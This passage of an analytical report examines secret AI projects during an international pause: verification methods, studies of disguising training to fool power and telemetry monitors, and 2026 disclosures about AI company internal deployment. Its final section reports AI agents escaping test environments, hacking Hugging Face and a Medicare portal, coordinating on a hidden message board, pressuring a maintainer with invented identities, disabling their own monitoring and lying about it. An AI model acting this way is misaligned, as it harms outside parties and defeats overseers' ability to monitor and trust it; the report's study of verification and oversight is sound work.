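The timing of the deal matters for a similar reason. In the scenario, it starts about a year before AI can fully automate programming. One of the forecasters would worry much more about secret projects if the deal started after that point, because a cheater would then begin with AI systems that could do much of the remaining research.

By the earlier figures, a secret project that is 14 times slower than a leading company would need 14 years to reach superintelligence if the company was a year away when the deal began, but only three and a half years if the company was three months away. At a 20 per cent yearly chance of detection, overseers' chance of finding the project in time would fall from 96 per cent to 54 per cent. A later deal would also come when there were more chips to hide. AI agents already do a substantial part of the research work at OpenAI and Anthropic,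 so governments that want the longer delay may not have much time to reach an agreement.

### What happens to the legal chips if the deal collapses

Building up legal compute to stay ahead of a secret project creates its own danger. Tom Davidson calls this compute "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while software progress is largely on hold. If the deal then fails, companies and governments can use all those chips for the research they had postponed.

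Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, five times faster. It would therefore run 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With the AI Futures Project's own best guess of six, the factors would be 36 and about 1,300. The 2040 figures extend the rule far beyond present experience, and some experiments take time no matter how many chips are available. But even a tenfold acceleration would leave governments little time to react.

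The forecasters also consider a collapse of the deal much more likely than a successful secret project. The scenario team gives the deal about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or degrading significantly by 2040, five times its figure for a secret project matching top experts undetected. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites an estimate of 48 per cent within ten years. A policy that made a secret project less likely but a collapse more likely would not be worth adopting.

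The AI Futures Project proposes making the build-up of chips reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down, either with kill switches or by attacking data centres in third countries. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that neither had to bomb the other's territory. If this worked, it would remove much of the danger posed by the new chips. But both governments would have to act within days, just after they had stopped cooperating, and any legal chips that survived would far outnumber the hidden ones the plan was designed to outpace.

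Governments could avoid the build-up by limiting compute and letting algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project thinks this might be easier to enforce, and one supporter of the idea guesses that heavy limits on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years. But this would also help a secret project. Its 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain 0.25 per cent of a frozen world total of 200 million, instead of shrinking to 0.0025 per cent after a hundredfold expansion, and it could use the improved algorithms. The choice between the two versions depends largely on whether a secret project or a broken deal is the greater threat. Based on the scenario team's odds, a broken deal deserves more attention than it gets in a model of secret projects.

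### Running a supervised project for comparison

International authorities could test some of these guesses by running a supervised "shadow" project, an idea MIRI has discussed, with only as many chips as they think a cheater has. The case for this grows the longer a halt lasts, because governments would have a fairly good idea during the first year of what a secret project could do, but after a decade their estimates might differ enormously.

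MIRI mainly doubts that the shadow project would be safe. It says that if international supervision could make superintelligence development safe, there would be little reason to halt development. The project's discoveries would also be worth stealing, since they would be the methods that work with a limited supply of chips.

The authorities would still have to decide how many chips to give the test project. With the number at the top of MIRI's range, it would progress about 21 times as fast as with the number at the bottom, so the result could reassure or alarm governments depending on a number that nobody had measured. The test could improve estimates of how fast a group with a given number of chips progresses, but not of how many chips the real cheat has.

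Before any halt, governments could gather some evidence of how much a shortage of compute would slow a secret project. The AI Futures Project wants researchers to study how much software progress slows when developers cannot run large experiments. Companies could help by recording how much compute each advance took, including failed attempts. A team could also work for a few months with a thirtieth of its usual chips on problems well below the frontier. This trial would test the estimate of a sixfold slowdown without anyone building a more dangerous system, though it would not reproduce a decade of secret work.

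## Methods for detecting secret AI projects

How long a secret AI project stays hidden depends on what inspectors can check. Inspectors need to confirm that declared data centres are used only as their operators say, and to find data centres that nobody has declared. Checking declared sites is mostly an engineering problem, because inspectors know where the chips are and can attach equipment to them. Finding undeclared sites is closer to detective work, because they must first locate the chips.

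*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the work reported at a declared data centre took place, that it followed the rules, that the chips there did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters elsewhere. A sensible cheat will target the weakest check, so if three of them would each catch 95 per cent of violations and the fourth only 20 per cent, the whole system will catch about 20 per cent.

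### Six layers of verification

Baker and his colleagues group the available methods into six layers. A fully developed layer could cover all four checks on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work for inspectors to analyse | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing | Basic versions on sale, probably not secure enough against a state |
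| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Proposed |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Small violations fit within the margin of error | Laboratory tests and simulations |
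| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal | In use in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | In use in arms control |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the findings | In use |

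Several mediocre layers of detection could add up to a good system. If each of the six had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 95 per cent chance. But the layers are largely, not entirely, independent. The last three work best when somebody who knows the secret is willing to talk, so a government that keeps its staff loyal weakens all three at once.

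The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker and his colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers substantially improve them. The other three, which rely on people, could start with little preparation, so an agreement signed soon would depend mainly on those.

Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model across the groups. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment.

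### Telling training from other work

Many proposed agreements would let companies run existing models but not train large new ones. Training and running models use the same chips but produce different patterns of power and memory use. Four groups of tests published in 2026 show how well inspectors might recognise those patterns, using measurements that range from inside the chip to a meter for the whole building.

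In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power and memory use. These reveal nothing about the code or data. From 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, they built a classifier that correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier in response. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises when it had not seen that kind before. The readings also pass through software that the chips' operator controls, so inspectors could trust them only if the chips had tamper-proof reporting, which nobody has yet built.

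An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished between training, running models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training, and tested each against a classifier that had seen only the other disguises. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

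Both studies had to teach a classifier what training looks like, so training disguised in a new way might fool it. The alternative is to record only the permitted work and flag anything that doesn't match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of the model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

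At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors make the first recording of the permitted work. The monitor can then accept later training as normal and give no sign that anything is wrong.

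Inspectors may not be allowed to put a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked what inspectors could learn from a single meter on the building's electricity supply. In a large training run, all the chips alternate together between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, a program that looked for this rhythm detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

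Only one of eight disguises worked well. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with the disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, a cheat with 100,000 chips could do only as much training as about 27,000 to 52,000 chips could do without the disguise.

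Watching for a day also reduces false alarms. A test run every five minutes with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce more than 1,400 false alarms a day across 500 data centres. The day-long test has a rate of 0.1 per cent, so it would produce about one every two days, which is few enough to investigate. The real figure could be higher because other computing with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm. Nobody has yet tried the method on a working data centre.

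### How much work a power meter can miss

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. The energy needed for each operation varies with the type of calculation and the chip's settings, which the operator controls. If an operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit could take between 8 and 12 joules, inspectors have to accept a total of up to 1,200 joules. An operator that did the declared work with 800 joules could use the other 400 for 50 undeclared units.

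Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much work could be hidden from a power meter. In the theoretical worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the theoretical limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

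At a site with 100,000 chips, even 5.9 per cent of the computing would equal the work of 5,900 chips, more than enough to repeat the published experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations. The other detectors might still catch hidden training. They would be less useful against a project whose AI systems did research by reading, reasoning and writing code, because this looks like any other use of a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the line between training and running models may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

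Scher suggests checking what people ask AI systems to do and what the systems produce. AI companies already scan for forbidden uses such as cyberattacks, and they could scan for AI research too. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every conversation would be much harder.

### Checking training code against known methods

A small secret project that discovered a better training method would need far more chips to exploit it, so its leaders might be tempted to use a declared data centre for the last step.

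Inspectors could detect secret research by reviewing the code for every large training run. The operator would submit the code in advance, and inspectors would compare each method in it with a list of approved ones. Methods that researchers knew before the agreement, or that have no bearing on frontier AI, would pass. If a method was new and relevant, inspectors would ask where it came from. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms because it could expose research at sites inspectors had never visited.

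Nobody has built an AI system that reviews a company's training code for inspectors. Programmers already use automated tools, including AI ones, to search code for bugs and security holes, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them for this purpose. Automated review would let a company keep its code from human inspectors unless the software found a problem. But the reviewing AI would have to be competent and hard to trick, and inspectors would have to know that the approved code was the code that ran. They could check that by re-running parts of the training on trusted computers.

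Independent testers could look for signs of secret projects by measuring the abilities of AI models. If research and compute are both under control, models should not suddenly improve, so an unexplained jump in ability would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. This method requires access to the model. Test results could justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict abilities precisely and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

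### Tracking chips to find undeclared data centres

Scher concludes that data centres unknown to the authorities are the most difficult problem. They can run both forbidden experiments and unmonitored AI systems that do research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for suspicious buildings. If inspectors follow every chip from the factory, a secret data centre cannot get the chips it needs.

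Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC dominates the making of the chips themselves, three companies produce the fast memory they need, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If the tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether.

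Chips could also help to verify their own location. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if somebody copies that key to another device. Current chips probably need better protection before governments can rely on this method.

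None of these methods would find the millions of chips already in circulation. When an agreement began, governments would have to locate those chips through company records and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of an agreement to fail as AI methods become more efficient, because projects could use smaller sites and inspectors would have to check a larger number of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention went to controlling chips at known sites.

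### Informants, interviews and surprise inspections

Scher's catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research. Eight are for covert projects, and most of these are methods that police, spies and arms inspectors have long used. Of the rest, 12 are for known organisations that might break the rules, five are for declared chips, and three are for keeping dangerous methods and models from spreading.

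Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert projects. His model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects from offenders, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need another source of money, because a secret government project would not produce a fine to share. It might also need to offer asylum to informants and their families. A well-known place to report would help too, since some of the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's gene-edited babies had no obvious authority to tell.

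Intelligence agencies could look for large chip rentals, as well as track who has been hired or has stopped publishing. American and Soviet negotiators accepted this kind of monitoring in the arms treaties that began with SALT I in 1972, which let each side use its own satellites and other technical means and forbade the other to interfere. Undercover officers could also pose as chip dealers or as researchers looking for illegal work, which might expose a project while it was still trying to recruit.

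Scher would also have inspectors question researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Better lie detectors would make such interviews more useful. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and that country has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so nobody knows whether a government would open a secret laboratory to inspectors. Scher suggests having an international judge approve AI searches and giving the host country a say in choosing the judge.

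All these methods except reliable lie detection exist already, though no international body has used them to enforce an AI agreement.

### Training spread over many small sites

A secret AI project with thousands of chips can spread them across many locations. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a project that divides one training run among small sites connected by the internet. MIRI's draft treaty already banned this, but each site could stay below the limit of 16 H100s. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger project.

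To see how serious the gap was, MIRI reviewed experiments on this kind of training and built a simulator to predict how well it would work with many more sites. It then added a memory limit to the draft. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to be registered even if its computing speed was below the limit. According to the simulator, this would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites. The exact figures are uncertain because the predictions go well beyond any training run attempted so far.

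The project would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI argues that a cheat could not be sure all of the technicians would keep quiet, and that an inspection of one site might turn up links to the others. The argument is convincing for a project of that size, although most technicians might believe they were looking after ordinary business computers. If better algorithms reduced the number of sites to a few dozen, there would be far fewer people who might report the project and far fewer sites for inspectors to find.

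### How soon the methods could be ready

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated in *Verification for International AI Governance* what governments could verify immediately and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judged that rules on computing in data centres were not yet verifiable but would be after five years, perhaps sooner. They thought an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, also unverifiable at the time, might be verifiable after five years. They expected detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain difficult to verify even then, because armies will not let a rival examine the computers inside their weapons.

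The estimate for data centres is encouraging because Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that training could be spread over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly and that armies and spy agencies would be among the users. But their positive conclusion applies to checking known data centres, which is easier than finding undeclared ones. They left that second task largely to satellites and spies.

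The report expects separate monitoring devices to be much quicker to introduce than new security features inside chips. Engineers might design, build and install the devices with as little as several months of concentrated work. New features would take several years, because they would have to go through the chip industry's design process and the new chips would then have to replace the old ones. Five years after the report's publication is July 2030, a few months after the deal in *AI 2040* takes full effect. Serious work on verification has hardly begun, because so few people are working on it.

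### A signal that proves nothing

Most evidence of a secret project would be ambiguous. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has one. They then learn that several of the rival's leading AI researchers have stopped publishing, which they judge five times as likely if there is a project as if there is none.

Suppose that ten of 100 countries in the same position have a secret project. If researchers fall silent in half of those ten and in a tenth of the other 90, the analysts will see the signal in 14 countries, five of which have a project. The chance that their rival has one is therefore 5 in 14, or about 36 per cent. A public accusation would be wrong nearly two times out of three, but a 36 per cent chance of a project that might kill everyone is far too high to ignore.

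A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 74 per cent. If both signals had the same innocent cause, such as a new military laboratory unrelated to forbidden AI, the second would add little. If, instead, an inspection able to find 80 per cent of such projects found nothing, the estimate would fall back to 10 per cent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding to suspicions in steps. The inspecting side could ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, then demand closer monitoring there. If doubts remained, it could insist on a temporary shutdown of some clusters or impose limited penalties. Each step produces better evidence or puts more pressure on a cheat. But the inspections also let a rival see things that an innocent government may have good reasons to hide.

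### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a conflict between verification and secrecy when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 they could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using instruments alone, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each visit would reassure the Americans but also give them a chance to spy.

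Scientists could not have calculated the right number of inspections, because it depended on how much doubt to accept, which was a political choice. In an invented example where one of 20 unexplained tremors in a year was a bomb, three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. The governments also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections should work, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

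Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, thinks AI agreements could face the same conflict. He gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check the size of a run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its weak points were.

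A government that feared spying would give inspectors less information, leaving more doubt about whether it was cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because a program that is good at finding forbidden training may be equally good at extracting secrets from the same data, including data that inspectors stored years earlier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about arms control in general.

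Doubts about detection can be real and still serve a political purpose. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects opponents of AI agreements to argue similarly, claiming that any conceivable method of cheating makes a whole agreement worthless.

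### Checks that keep secrets

Harack and colleagues propose a partial solution in which a computer that both sides trust examines secret code and models, so inspectors may not need to see them. Equipment in the data centre would first produce a short digital fingerprint of the code and data used in each piece of work. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but the operator cannot change them later without changing the fingerprint. The operator would then send the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the fingerprints matched, run the inspectors' tests without showing them to the operator, and report only whether the work had followed the rules.

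Some of the technology for a neutral data centre already exists. Leading AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. No country has built such a data centre, and engineers do not yet know whether the existing features would withstand an attack by a major intelligence agency.

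At declared data centres, such checks would answer much of Daley's objection. A company could prove that it had used only approved methods without handing its code to a foreign official. Some information would still leak, since even a series of pass-or-fail results would show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Daley wants engineers to measure these leaks, and wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept.

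The checks would help much less at a site that a government has not declared. Inspectors cannot ask for a digital fingerprint from a building whose owner says it contains no AI chips, so they would have to go in. If it was a codebreaking centre, they would have learned a secret without finding a violation. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment. That would make some visits easier to accept, but armies and spy agencies want AI chips for their own secret work.

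Joint testing might reduce disagreement over how much doubt is acceptable. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to begin similar work on AI, in much shorter cycles, before their governments fix their positions. They would measure how quickly each method detects a secret project and how often its results are correct.

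## What AI companies do out of public view

Outsiders know where OpenAI and Anthropic are and who runs them, but can't see the models that staff use before release or most of the experiments behind those models. Such a company becomes a secret project, as defined here, if it hides the dangerous part of its work from those entitled to oversee it.

Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, analysed the risks of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They feared that a company might repeatedly use its best systems to build better ones, so that abilities rose quickly with no sign of it outside the company. A system with harmful goals would then be where it could most easily influence its successors. A company might also gain enormous economic or political power before any government noticed. Most rules applied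 at release, so Stix and colleagues wanted safety policies to cover internal use as well, with controls on access to new systems and some reporting to governments.

Evidence of this gap between internal use and release is now easy to find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. The public learned about them on 26 March, when Fortune reported that Claude Mythos existed after a data leak. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model, and in April it announced that selected organisations would get Mythos Preview to secure their software. Amodei lists the delay among the costly things his company has done for safety. The delay probably reduced the risk of criminals misusing the model, but it did not reduce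 the risk that Stix and colleagues described, because Anthropic's researchers were already using the model in March.

The companies state their general aim publicly. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Piper is convinced that the public would try to stop the companies if it understood what they were doing. If so, the public has missed information that is available on the companies' own websites. The details are harder to get. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published on 14 October, presented a report on the companies' work on self-improving AI as a rare look at the subject.

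### What outside reviewers could see

METR has had some of the closest views of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of the people who ran the project described its limits in July on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read (all four companies said no), but it couldn't ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people within METR could discuss what the companies had told them.

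A friend of the blog's author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the plans. The comparison is good because even an honest owner may not know.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version, so it could judge the passages the public would not see. In May, METR (2026) criticised the section on automated research in another Anthropic report. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of newer evidence, including its own tests.

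Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covered some unreleased models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic used the report to disclose several training mistakes and an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. These disclosures suggest that the company does not hide everything that embarrasses it.

The published version still left out important evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the internal version for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the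 public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic and METR knew about this possible weakness, but other readers could not have inferred it. The public learned of METR's judgement on 20 October, but not of the examples.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. METR says the company's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter the conclusions.

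METR published two more documents on 5 November, after working inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" under way at the time.

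METR's assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. thezvi points out that unreleased models made the acceleration clear, while someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

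Some of the evidence available to the public was poor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions informal staff polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

Anthropic has since agreed to wider access. In October it gave six METR staff work space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the company cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the step but said that six people could not audit a frontier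 laboratory, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also disclosed that one member of the team that worked inside Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. These ties are a reason for caution, but METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that the ties haven't silenced it.

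### How outsiders learned about failures

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The table below compares some of the year's disclosures about OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What happened | Who knew earlier | When outsiders learned | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
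| Anthropic had Mythos-class models by February | Anthropic | 26 March | Fortune report after a data leak |
| Claude entered real computer systems during tests | Nobody, until Anthropic searched its records | 30 July and 9 September | Company reports |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company | OpenAI and Hugging Face | July, with more in August | Company statements and a conference talk |
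| Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a test | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | The institute's report |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June | OpenAI | September, for the government | Notice to the government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in safety tests | OpenAI | 28 September | Wall Street Journal report |
| Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than published evidence suggested | Anthropic and METR | 20 October | METR's review |

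The delay in the Medicare case is the most troubling. Australian officials did not know for about three months that an outside AI system had broken into a government health portal, so they could not look for other damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends on when it discovered the breach.

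OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face case was incomplete. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI at first indicated that the agents were undergoing a cybersecurity test, but that its staff later said in a conference talk that many were still in training. The agents had broken out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. They had also built a message board on OpenAI's systems to coordinate with one another, and OpenAI did not notice it for months.

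Anthropic was also slow to find out what its models had done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity, but missed the fourth, from January. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

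If METR hadn't asked for transcripts, Anthropic might have taken longer to find the January incident. Outside scrutiny can therefore help even when a company has nothing it wants to hide. It also helps when outsiders run the tests themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In one of these actions, according to Bot Mutiny, the model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute disclosed the incident first, and Anthropic published its analysis 11 weeks later.

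Companies can disclose only what their monitoring catches, and AI agents have started to interfere with that monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behavior might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

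OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after a warning that the public had not yet heard. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model did not meet OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The cancellation kept it from customers, but outsiders can't inspect the rules that determine whether OpenAI can still use it in its own research.

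### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accuses the three of a "breach of trust" and says an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

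The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI and the researchers know what information was involved, and METR may know what it received from Korbak, but the public has only the two accounts. Both could be partly true, because a researcher might break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. A company that invites outside review would do well to write down in advance what its staff may tell the reviewers.

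The week of the dismissals, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his statement that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. His complaint was mainly about the companies' culture and did not reveal a particular hidden danger. It is still some evidence, since few people were better placed to see how OpenAI turned test results into public documents.

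### Commercial secrecy and hidden danger

Ordinary commercial secrecy protects information that would help a competitor, such as a training method or a release date, while concealment of danger keeps people from learning about a risk they could have guarded against. Withholding a single piece of evidence can do both. For example, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress would help Anthropic's rivals, but they would also help governments judge how soon AI might start improving itself. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding them may be sincere, but that doesn't help the public check METR's conclusion.

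Most of the year's evidence points to commercial secrecy and late or incomplete disclosure. Several failures happened simply because the companies didn't know what their own agents were doing. The strongest evidence of concealed danger is METR's finding about the withheld monitoring examples, followed by its finding that the August report understated how fast Anthropic was accelerating. Neither finding proves intent to mislead. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach long before September, that would be a clearer case, because the Australian government obviously needed the information.

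None of these cases shows a company hiding an entire dangerous project. But the cases come from company statements, approved reviews, resignations and leaks, and these sources would not reveal a project that a company had hidden successfully.

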